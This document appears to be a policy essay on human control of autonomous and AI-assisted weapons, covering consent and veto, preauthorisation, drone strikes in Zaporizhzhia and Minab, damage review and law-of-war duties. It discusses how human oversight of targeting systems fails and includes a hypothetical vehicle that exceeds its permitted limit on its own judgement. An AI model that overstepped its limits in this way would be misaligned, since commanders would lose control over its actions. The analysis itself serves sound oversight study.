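Under a veto, the operator may see the same information as under consent, but the attack goes ahead if they hesitate. This matters most when proposals arrive together. If 12 arrive at once, with a review window of 30 seconds, and each takes eight seconds to check, the operator can check three. The other nine attacks do not happen if consent is required, but go ahead unchecked if the operator has only a veto. A ship's crew may want that if the nine targets are incoming missiles, but it would be hard to justify if they were trucks in a town.

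A person who preauthorises an attack knows the target's description, the area and the period, but not the particular object that will be attacked. Much can change after launch, as with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s but never used in combat. According to CNAS, a crew would fire it towards a ship's estimated position, and if it found nothing there it would search the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that moves at 30 knots for half an hour can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. The officer who approved the launch would know which ship they wanted to sink but could not know what other ships had entered that area.

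Preauthorisation can, however, allow more careful thought than consent at the time of the attack. The person preauthorising it may have had days to study maps, compare intelligence and ask a lawyer, while an operator with ten seconds to consent has more recent information but almost no time to think about it.

The gap between approval and impact can also be very small. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition selects a vehicle on its own within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. The crew approves an attack on the group rather than on individual vehicles, but does so shortly before impact and only for that small area. A weapon that searched a city for a week would also act on prior approval, but far more could change in that time.

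Someone other than the person who started an attack can have the power to stop it. When a force goes looking for targets, a mistaken stop usually means a lost opportunity, while a mistaken attack may kill the wrong people. This is a good reason to let more people stop such an attack than start one. Those able to stop it might include a controller with a different video feed or a soldier who can see the target. In defence, a mistaken stop can be the worse error, since it may let a missile hit a ship. Each extra person with this power also needs a working link to the weapon, which an enemy can jam or imitate.

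### When approval contributes little

A person can have full authority to refuse attacks and still have hardly any effect on which attacks happen. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure this effect, which it calls causal responsibility. The term refers to the person's own contribution to the outcome, not to blame or legal liability.

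Let Y be the machine's classification of an object, either "target" or "not a target", and let Z be what finally happens to the object, either an attack or no attack. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about whether the object will be attacked, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider learns the machine's classification. The person's share is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the object will be attacked, and 1 if it provides no information about that.

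Suppose a machine classifies 20% of objects as targets, and the operator approves attacks on 95% of those and attacks nothing else. Then 19% of all objects are attacked, and the outsider's uncertainty about whether a given object will be attacked, H(Z), is about 0.70 bits. Once the outsider knows the machine's classification, about 0.06 bits remain. The operator's share is therefore about 8%, even though no attack can happen without their approval.

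In Douer and Meyer's own numerical case, one object in five is a real target. The operator and the machine each observe a different property of every object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. Each has a sensitivity, which is the gap between the average reading for targets and the average for everything else, in standard deviations. The operator behaves rationally and knows how good the machine is. The human share drops below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as high.

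The operator's share in this model is low because they have weak evidence and rightly defer to much stronger evidence most of the time, not because they are lazy or careless. If the operator has no evidence except the machine's classification, their decision depends on it entirely and their share is zero. Approval therefore matters more when the operator has a separate source of information.

The operator's share also rises when they weigh errors differently from the designers. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10% if both set similar thresholds for attacking, but 40–50% if their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who worries far more about killing civilians than the programmers did will overrule the machine more often. Whether that is desirable depends on whose weighing of the errors should count, which is one of the main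 points in the dispute over advance control.

In the model, consent and veto can produce the same score because the person always decides in time. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they leave time out. If the person had 30 seconds to review 12 proposals, the two arrangements would give very different results.

Another weakness is that the measure counts an operator's influence whether or not it does any good. In the example above, an operator who tossed a coin to decide on each of the machine's proposals would have a share of 43%. An operator who rejected only one proposal in a thousand would have a share of about 0.3%, even if every rejected target was a hospital. A low share is good reason to suspect that approval has become a formality, but being sure would require checking what the operator rejected.

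### How air defences combine limits with automatic fire

Air defences were among the first weapons to need automatic fire, because attackers could arrive faster than a crew could deal with them. CNAS traces the US military's interest in automatic air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic bombers. Aegis on ships and Patriot on land have had automatic modes since the 1980s.

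These systems combine all three arrangements. People first set limits on what the system may attack. A rule might cover objects in a certain sector that fly above a certain speed, head towards the ship and do not answer an identification signal as friendly aircraft would. The crew can require approval for each launch when there is time, for instance when a single aircraft behaves oddly. In a large raid, the crew switch to automatic, and the system fires at whatever fits the rule unless they take back control.

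The person who switches a ship's air defences to automatic knows more than most people who preauthorise an attack. They can see on the current radar picture roughly how many objects the firing rule would cover, and they can switch back as soon as the raid ends. The rule also identifies missiles fairly well, since few civilian objects fly at a ship very low and very fast. It is less reliable for aircraft, and air defences have shot down airliners and friendly planes, sometimes after a person decided to fire. But when a missile is about to hit the ship, failing to fire may be more dangerous than firing at the wrong object.

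### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. Three people died, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. The main account is a New York Times investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told the newspaper that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself.

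The evidence for the different parts of this account varies a good deal.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion killed three people | News reports; an early count gave two dead and nine injured | Well established |
| Some Russian drones in the city carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software | Reporters photographed it in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia recognised its product | Well established for those two drones |
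| The drone in this strike carried one too | Ukrainian examination of the wreckage | Ukrainian account, without public Russian confirmation |
| Nobody was steering it | The drones had no antennas | An inference that fits other explanations |
| Its software could recognise and attack propane tanks | Ukrainian officials' reading of unencrypted code on the module | Ukrainian account, and the most important evidence |
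| It had chosen the propane tanks on this flight | What its developers had trained it to recognise | An inference, which Kramer reports as "most likely" |

The missing antennas prove little by themselves because, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without them could be following a programmed route. The code is better evidence, but it shows only what the drone could do. The drone hit a wall before reaching any tank, so the point of impact cannot show which object the software had selected, or whether it had selected one yet. A log of its in-flight detections would settle this. The deaths are also not evidence that the software mistook a person for a propane tank, because the drone exploded short of its target.

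The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both relay the New York Times's findings, so neither independently confirms them. The claim of a "first" is also narrow. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) passes on a New Scientist report that, according to the manufacturer, ten autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test two years earlier.

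If the Ukrainian account is right, people preauthorised the strike and chose the place and the type of object to attack. In that case, a person made the most serious decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The software only chose which part of the station to hit, so the case is a poor example of a machine deciding whom to kill.

The Zaporizhzhia attack is a better example of an attack that nobody could stop. An air-defence crew in automatic mode watches the same sky as its system and can switch it off. Without a radio link, nobody could have seen people near the petrol station and turned the drone away. A missile with fixed coordinates has the same defect, and Kramer notes that a drone of this kind can be more accurate than such a missile. The limits on targets also differ from those in air defence, because a rule about fast objects approaching a ship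 excludes most civilian objects, while a rule about propane tanks at a petrol station describes a civilian object.

### The case for judging each attack

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues that a human should decide on every lethal attack in close ground combat, although his main example is his own mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos recalls that he gave permission to fire, his men hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

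He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he does not want it to decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, soldiers work out which by judging intent and context, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, so he objects less to Aegis than to an armed robot in a street.

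Others on this side set conditions for what counts as a human decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), requires the person to have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and to be accountable for the result. This standard rules out a hurried approval as well as an unsupervised machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants people to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

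Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes probably the best objection in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and one appears. A soldier would look at how it moves, when it arrived and what it is near. Santoro argues that developers can put those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. He gives a similar answer to people who say combat is too novel for software, arguing that a situation that a model trained on a great deal of data can't handle is unlikely to be easy for one exhausted person.

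Santoro adds that somebody has to choose between missing more real threats and killing more bystanders. He thinks accountable people should make this choice beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on who is on duty. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator may overrule a better machine because they weigh these errors differently. On Santoro's view, such an operator is a source of inconsistency.

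Santoro's claim concerns an operator who has no more information than the system, but soldiers sometimes have more. For example, they may have spoken to the van's driver an hour ago. Separate evidence can improve a joint decision even when the person is less accurate than the machine. It may also be enough for a person to notice that a situation is strange and hold fire, without classifying it correctly. Software can do this too, but only if its developers have found a way for it to detect unfamiliar situations.

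Ramos's mistake doesn't clearly support either side. His sources all agreed and were all wrong, so a machine with the same intercepts and sightings might well have fired too. The case shows why he cares about accountability. He told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. Santoro replies that armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and can extend those distinctions to engineers, buyers and senior leaders. That seems workable where somebody ignored a known fault, but it is less clear what happens when 20 people each made a small and reasonable decision and the weapon still attacked a school.

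### The case for deciding in advance

People who favour advance control think the debate wrongly concentrates on the moment a weapon is released. Ekelhof (2018) attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than 50 military practitioners for *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*. She describes a NATO process in which political leaders approve sets of targets before the military's targeting process begins. Commanders then turn broad objectives into tasks, and staff build and rank a list of targets. By her account, intelligence personnel arguably do 85–90% of the targeting work. Ekelhof would rather discuss autonomous targeting than autonomous weapons because the person who releases the weapon makes one late decision in a long series.

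Her argument also implies that if people choose targets mostly through intelligence work, they can lose control at that stage even if a human still launches the attack. She warns that careless use of autonomous technology could lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

Early decisions cannot take account of later facts, such as who will be in a truck three days after an officer approves attacks on its type. Supporters of advance control can answer that armies already accept this uncertainty when they fire artillery or long-range missiles, and that they can reduce it by choosing fixed targets or keeping an observer nearby. This is a fair answer, but it implies that advance approval suits a fixed target such as a radar station much better than a truck.

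The engineer Mary Cummings proposes certification as the main form of human control, with people establishing a weapon's reliability before anyone uses it. This directly addresses the problem of operator fatigue, but it requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single wrong attack. The enemy will also try to create conditions that nobody tested. Supporters can reply that soldiers' training can't cover every condition either, and that a force can withdraw a certificate when the software or the conditions change. But because certification happens before the weapon is used, it can't show who is near a particular target at the time of an attack.

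Devitt proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for weapons that will be out of contact or act too fast for anyone to intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Before signing, a commander would work through many cases with experts and in simulation. Trainers would slow down a fast system so the commander could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater patrol, so the commander did not lose interest. The commander's approval would not be valid if they had received only part of the relevant information.

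She raises the best objection herself. Much evidence shows that medical advance directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and earlier conversations seldom covered what actually happens. She replies that a force can limit a machine to a few functions it can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Her reply addresses unpredictable machines better than unpredictable surroundings. A doctor who reads an outdated directive may also realise that the patient never imagined this situation, while a weapon will apply the instruction as its developers encoded it.

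*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) borrows Devitt's term but gives the machine more freedom. It would let a machine interpret the commander's intent, whereas Devitt would approve a well-defined set of actions. The paper builds on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to subordinates. It argues that constant human control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can break.

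Their fictional example is a robotic vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour while it is under way.

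This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance, because waiting could have killed the patient and the vehicle exceeded its limit by only a little over a minute on a one-hour journey. The same principle would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a missile launcher and to stay out of a certain district, and the launcher drives into that district just as the link fails. A drone that put the commander's main aim first would follow the launcher. The American rule on time and area limits would require the drone to stop or ask for further input.

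Hepworth and colleagues could reply that a commander can state which limits are absolute, and their example does not involve an attack. They also accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command among people, does not apply to machines. A human subordinate who disobeys an order for a good reason relies on experience and values that the commander shares, and may have to defend the choice afterwards. Until machines have some equivalent, it seems safer to let them use judgement about how to carry out an attack, but not about the limits of their permission.

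### Stopping a system instead of a single attack

Santoro would still have operators watch the system's overall performance and step in when the pattern of attacks drifts from what they expected. He thinks this is more realistic than having them overrule individual decisions under fire. Operators would then have a veto over the system's continued use.

This kind of supervision can catch faults that look harmless one at a time, but only after some wrong attacks have happened. Suppose a weapon normally attacks the wrong object 2% of the time, and a change in the enemy's camouflage raises this to 10%. If operators suspend the weapon after two wrong attacks in any group of 20, they have only about a 60% chance of noticing the change in the first 20 attacks. With a stricter rule, they would notice sooner but would also suspend a healthy system more often. Monitoring therefore makes most sense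 as an addition to good limits, especially where an error would waste a missile rather than kill civilians.

It also depends on somebody finding out what each weapon hit, because operators cannot otherwise count wrong attacks. The weapon may not provide this information.

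## What should people decide after an attack?

After an attack, people have to judge what it did to the target and whether to attack again. They also have to find out whether it harmed civilians or broke the law, and decide whether the system involved should keep its permissions. These tasks can all be called "review", but some are much more urgent than others. An air-defence truck that survives a strike may fire at an aircraft within minutes. An investigation of civilian harm can usually take weeks, and so can a decision about permissions, as long as somebody can suspend the system in the meantime. The argument that people are too slow is therefore much weaker for these two tasks than for defence against an incoming missile.

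### Judging the damage and attacking again

A battle damage assessment covers the physical damage and whether the target can still function. Software assesses physical damage fairly well. It aligns images from before and after the attack and marks changes, such as a new crater, a collapsed roof or a burnt vehicle. When there are hundreds of strikes to assess, it can finish this work much sooner than analysts could.

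Image analysis does much worse with anything the images don't show. If a truck's radar stops transmitting after a missile strike, the missile may have wrecked it or the crew may have switched it off. A burnt shape may be a decoy, and a small hole in a roof may lie above a gutted room or an intact one. Civilian deaths are especially hard to see from above because a collapsed building hides the people inside it, so an image without visible bodies is very weak evidence that nobody died.

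If software wrongly reports a target as destroyed, a launcher may survive and fire. The opposite mistake can lead to a needless second strike. In 100 attacks that destroy 80 targets, software that mistakes one wreck in ten for an intact target will propose eight needless strikes. By the time of a second strike, neighbours and ambulance crews may have gathered around the wreck. A second strike should therefore count as a new engagement, with a new identification and a new estimate of who is nearby, even if the first strike was approved only minutes earlier.

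Missile defence at sea is the main exception to the rule that a person should decide again before a second shot. A ship can fire an interceptor, check by radar whether the missile is still approaching, and fire again if it is, because the radar directly measures the threat and the grounds for the first shot still hold. A commander might reasonably extend this to a drone attacking a truck on an empty road, and authorise one more missile in advance if the first visibly misses, the drone never loses sight of the truck and nobody comes near it. If the truck is in a town, the operator should decide again.

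### Why a system should not be the only judge of its own success

Suppose a weapon attacks 100 objects that its software has classified as radar trucks, but ten are civilian lorries. If it destroys 80% of each type, it destroys 72 radar trucks and eight lorries. If the same software then assesses the damage, it will report 80 radar trucks destroyed, just as it would if all 100 objects had been radar trucks. More images of the wrecks won't reveal the error if the software carries over its original labels.

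This kind of error can also reinforce itself. If developers train the next version on these reports, the training data will include every destroyed lorry as an example of a successful attack on a radar truck.

The evidence has to come from a separate source, as it does when staff reconfirm a target. After an attack, sources can include a hospital or people who live nearby. The unit that launched the attack also needs an outside check, because its members chose the target and probably want to believe they were right.

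### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 and notes that there is no final count.

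The head of US Central Command, which carried out the strike, ordered an investigation that began in March. The Pentagon has not published it, so the public knows its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributes the same findings to a Bloomberg News investigation, so later articles that repeat them are not independent confirmation.

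The officials told the Los Angeles Times that many smaller failures led to the strike. US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, later reviews of the building did not update that database either.

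The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets and coordinate operations. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, but before this war they did much of the work in several minutes. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

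Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised doubts about the school.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. This is compatible with the account of the officials, who did not describe a malfunction but said that staff counted on a check that Maven did not perform. People working by hand from the same database might also have listed the school, although over several hours someone might have looked at a newer picture. The finding about "over-reliance" is therefore mostly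 about how people used Maven and reveals little about the software's accuracy.

Time pressure seems to have mattered too, though it is easy to overstate. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds per decision, but that figure holds only if one team decides on all of them in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each decision, and planners had begun choosing first-day targets before the war started.

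United Nations investigators were harsher than the unnamed officials. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly, not just negligently. They also explained the error differently. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it adequately. The Pentagon officials emphasised an outdated classification of the building. Both accounts could be true, but the errors have different remedies. A recent image could have corrected the classification, while the report of the commander's location needed a second source.

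The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. In the replies Gulf News quotes, they criticise the UN Human Rights Council and offer no other explanation of the strike. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October unnamed sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way. On 22 November 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site, reported that the causes were still undisclosed (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

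The UN experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that they cited survivors who said it was struck twice. Damage assessment software that only compared the impacts with the aim point would have recorded the attack as a success. So would a count of targets hit, which is how the Pentagon mostly reported on the campaign. 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, gives the Pentagon's figure as 13,000 targets in the first weeks.

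### What to record before anything goes wrong

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the target. As War on the Rocks notes, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Reviewers can't do this if a system proposes targets in a way nobody can trace, so somebody has to decide before the mission what data the system will store.

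| Record | What reviewers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data as the system received it | What was visible at the time, including people near the target |
| Source and date of the intelligence | Whether the grounds for the attack were still current |
| Software version, settings and thresholds | Which other attacks the same fault may have affected |
| Alternatives considered | Which other objects, weapons or times the system ranked lower, and whether the operator saw them |
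| Confidence shown to the operator | Whether the display conveyed any doubt |
| Operator inputs | What the person opened, questioned, changed or rejected |
| Timing | How long the review window was, and how much of it the person used |

With the saved data and the exact software version, reviewers can rerun a case and change one input at a time. They might replace an old image with a recent one and see whether the system still proposes the target. They can't test an analyst's memory this way. But some AI models give different answers to the same input, so reviewers may need to run a case many times. A rerun also shows which inputs mattered, but not necessarily why.

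An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, proposes that each unit record the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any doubts about the training data. Before authorisation, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and the origin of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A legal officer might also ask what the commander would want to know if there were ten more seconds to decide. The answer would be worth recording because it preserves a doubt that the commander had no time to resolve.

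Reviewers need to know which AI model produced a given recommendation, so a log that lists only "Maven" would be too vague. War on the Rocks writes that Maven ran Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, during the war with Iran. According to The Cove, a US executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, the day before the strike on Minab, and a court dispute followed. Nothing in the officials' account links these events to the strike, but they show that it can become uncertain which model a targeting system uses, for reasons unrelated to the model's performance.

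Checking the confidence score also requires records from many attacks. One wrong attack at 94% confidence doesn't show that the score is misleading, since even an accurate score would be wrong in about six of every hundred such cases. If 20 in a hundred are wrong, the score has overstated the system's accuracy to operators.

One-way drones destroy their own memory when they explode. A drone with a working link can send its data before impact, but one without a link may leave only fragments, as in Zaporizhzhia. A second drone that films the attack would at least preserve an outside view. Records of the consequences also matter, but forces do not always keep them. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

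### How many attacks to review

Investigators naturally begin with attacks that someone has complained about. A force should also review some attacks at random, including those that seemed to go well, because complaints leave out errors in places where nobody survived or could report them. The article on The Cove opens with a successful strike that a review limited to failures would not cover. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise it and has to invent a procedure on the spot.

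If a share *p* of attacks contains a certain error, the chance that a random review of *n* attacks misses it altogether is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If errors occur in 2% of attacks and reviewers examine 50 attacks, the chance that they find no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. They might then conclude that the system was fine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they would need to review 149 attacks.

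This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, perhaps because records are poor, the effective rate falls to 1%. A review of 50 cases then misses the error about 61% of the time, and the number of cases needed rises from 149 to 299.

The formula also assumes that reviewers draw each attack separately. In a campaign of 100 days with ten attacks a day, a faulty update might cause 20 errors, all on the same two days. A random draw of 50 attacks would miss all of them about 35% of the time. If reviewers picked five whole days at random, also 50 attacks, they would miss the errors 90% of the time. The formula also assumes a very large number of attacks. If there were only 200, four of them with the error, 105 reviews would be enough.

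Random review is a poor way to find rare disasters. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, so a random sample of 149 would have had at most about a 15% chance of including the school. The underlying fault may have been much more common. If 2% of the entries in the targeting database described buildings whose use had changed, checking 149 random entries against recent images would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such entry, and staff could have done this check before the war.

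### Whether the system keeps its permissions

Assigning blame requires strong proof, but restricting a system should require much less. By September, the Minab investigation had been almost complete for months, but there was still no official report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed its review of the intelligence behind the strike. Meanwhile, the war caused further civilian casualties, according to The Straits Times, though there is no public evidence that they had the same cause. Still, a force that waits for the final report before changing anything may repeat the error, so it makes sense to restrict a system provisionally once there is credible evidence of a fault.

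Commanders can limit the restriction to the stage where the fault arose. If damage-assessment software misclassifies wrecks as intact targets, they can let it keep sorting images but stop it from proposing second strikes. If a weapon has attacked the wrong object while operating under a human veto, they can require human approval before it attacks, or withdraw the weapon. Removing automatic fire from a ship's air defences could endanger the crew, so commanders need to plan in advance what would replace it.

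These decisions should belong to someone whose success doesn't depend on the number of attacks, and that person should set the triggers beforehand. After a bad strike in the middle of a campaign, there will always be a reason to keep going. (Commanders may also change permissions during a mission, but they then have only the evidence available at that moment.)

Decision-support systems are harder to restrict because they have no formal permission to attack. After Minab, a commander could still have required a recent image of each site on Maven's list before it went forward. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir added a function to the software to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said it had already caught some.

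This is probably an improvement, although it might not have saved the school, because a tool that reads only the main database would miss a warning stored in an unconnected system. The tool also gives staff a better reason to expect Maven to catch outdated intelligence, an expectation that misled them before, so they may now check less themselves. Only comparing the errors that people and software each catch would show whether the net effect is good.

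A force also has to decide when to restore a permission. The Cove raises the idea of a new legal review whenever developers update, retrain or replace the underlying model, and the same changes should prompt a review of permissions. Once developers have corrected a fault, 149 realistic trials without a recurrence would give 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 2% of cases. That may be enough for software that sorts images of wrecks, but a weapon that might attack a school would need far stronger evidence.

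### Review cannot undo a death

Review comes too late for the people killed in a wrong attack, so it is not a reason to give a machine more authority over attacks. An investigation can give the victims' families an explanation and an admission of responsibility, but after Minab the United States had publicly given them neither by late September.

Reviewing attacks can still protect the people who would be hit next. If a force makes 1,000 attacks a day and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, there will be 20 wrong attacks a day until someone finds the fault. Finding it on the second day instead of the tenth would prevent 160. This works only if the campaign lasts long enough for people to learn from it. When a force plans to hit most of its important targets on the first day, reviewers have to do most of their work beforehand, using the target list, exercises and records of earlier wars.

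## What do law and policy require at each stage?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of war applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but customary law binds them to the central rules on attacks.

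The Protocol places duties on states and on the people who plan or decide on attacks, and these duties arise at different points in an engagement. It does not mention autonomy or levels of human control.

### An attacker's duties in order

| Duty | Source | Whom it addresses | How far people can meet it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a new weapon | Protocol, Article 36 | The state | Entirely |
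| Verify the target | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Largely for a fixed site, much less for anything that moves |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Nobody by name | They can set a threshold, but doubt arises case by case |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Only while their assumptions about harm and military gain still hold |
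| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Article 57(2)(b) | Nobody by name | They can program some conditions for breaking off |
| Investigate suspected war crimes | Geneva Conventions of 1949, Article 87 of the Protocol, customary law | States and commanders | Not at all, though they can arrange to keep records |

The weapons review comes before any engagement. Under Article 36, a state must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, but it need not publish the result. The article does not specify when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. Lawyers also disagree about whether it covers decision-support software, which is not a weapon but may count as a new "means or method of warfare".

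The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy and wants some reviews to go faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 that asks lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to review an interceptor that attacks only small drones, but it would be very little time to review a weapon that searches a town for vehicles.

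The legal duty to verify targets covers most of the work of finding and tracking them. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Software can supply the evidence, but these people remain responsible for verification. What is feasible depends partly on their tools. If a program can compare a target list with last week's satellite images in a few minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that nobody had time to check.

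Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. An object normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, is likewise presumed not to be serving a military purpose. The Protocol does not set a percentage for doubt, so a classifier's 90% confidence does not by itself settle whether there is doubt in the legal sense. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The US Department of Defense moved towards the presumption in its 2023 revision of its law of war manual.

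Whoever sets the threshold in a targeting program therefore makes much of this legal decision for everyone who later uses the program. The presumption also applies only when someone has a doubt. If a database lists a school as a military compound and the display shows high confidence, the staff may have no doubt. Only the duty to verify can then prevent the mistake, because it requires people to look for reasons to doubt.

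### Proportionality and the duty to stop

Those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it is much less suited to judging the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plan and may change within an hour. For example, destroying a bridge may offer a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching but little once the column has turned back.

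People can still make this assessment in advance for some attacks. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) cites an American paper, submitted to the United Nations in 2018, that describes a weapon programmed to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex and compares its use to firing artillery at the same area. The comparison works because the whole area is a military objective, so it would fail for a weapon that searches a district where soldiers and civilians both live.

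It is harder to determine what counts as one attack, because the Protocol's definition of attacks as acts of violence against the adversary does not settle it. Suppose an officer sends ten drones to search an area for two hours and attack any missile launcher they find. If the whole mission is one attack, the officer can assess proportionality once, before launch. If each strike is an attack, somebody must be able to assess each one, or the mission's limits must be tight enough that the first assessment holds for every strike. Treating each strike as an attack seems better when strikes are far apart in time or place, because the officer cannot know at launch who will be near each launcher.

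The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The Protocol does not specify to whom this must become apparent. On a narrow reading, a commander could avoid the duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can watch. But Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, so a commander with two suitable missiles may have to use the one that someone can divert after launch.

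The United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. This is sensible for artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing. But a shell lands within a minute or so, while an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall may search for hours, and much can become apparent in that time. Designers can make the weapon break off when it detects a bus or a crowd. This helps to meet the purpose of the rule, but only for changes that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect.

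### The duty to investigate

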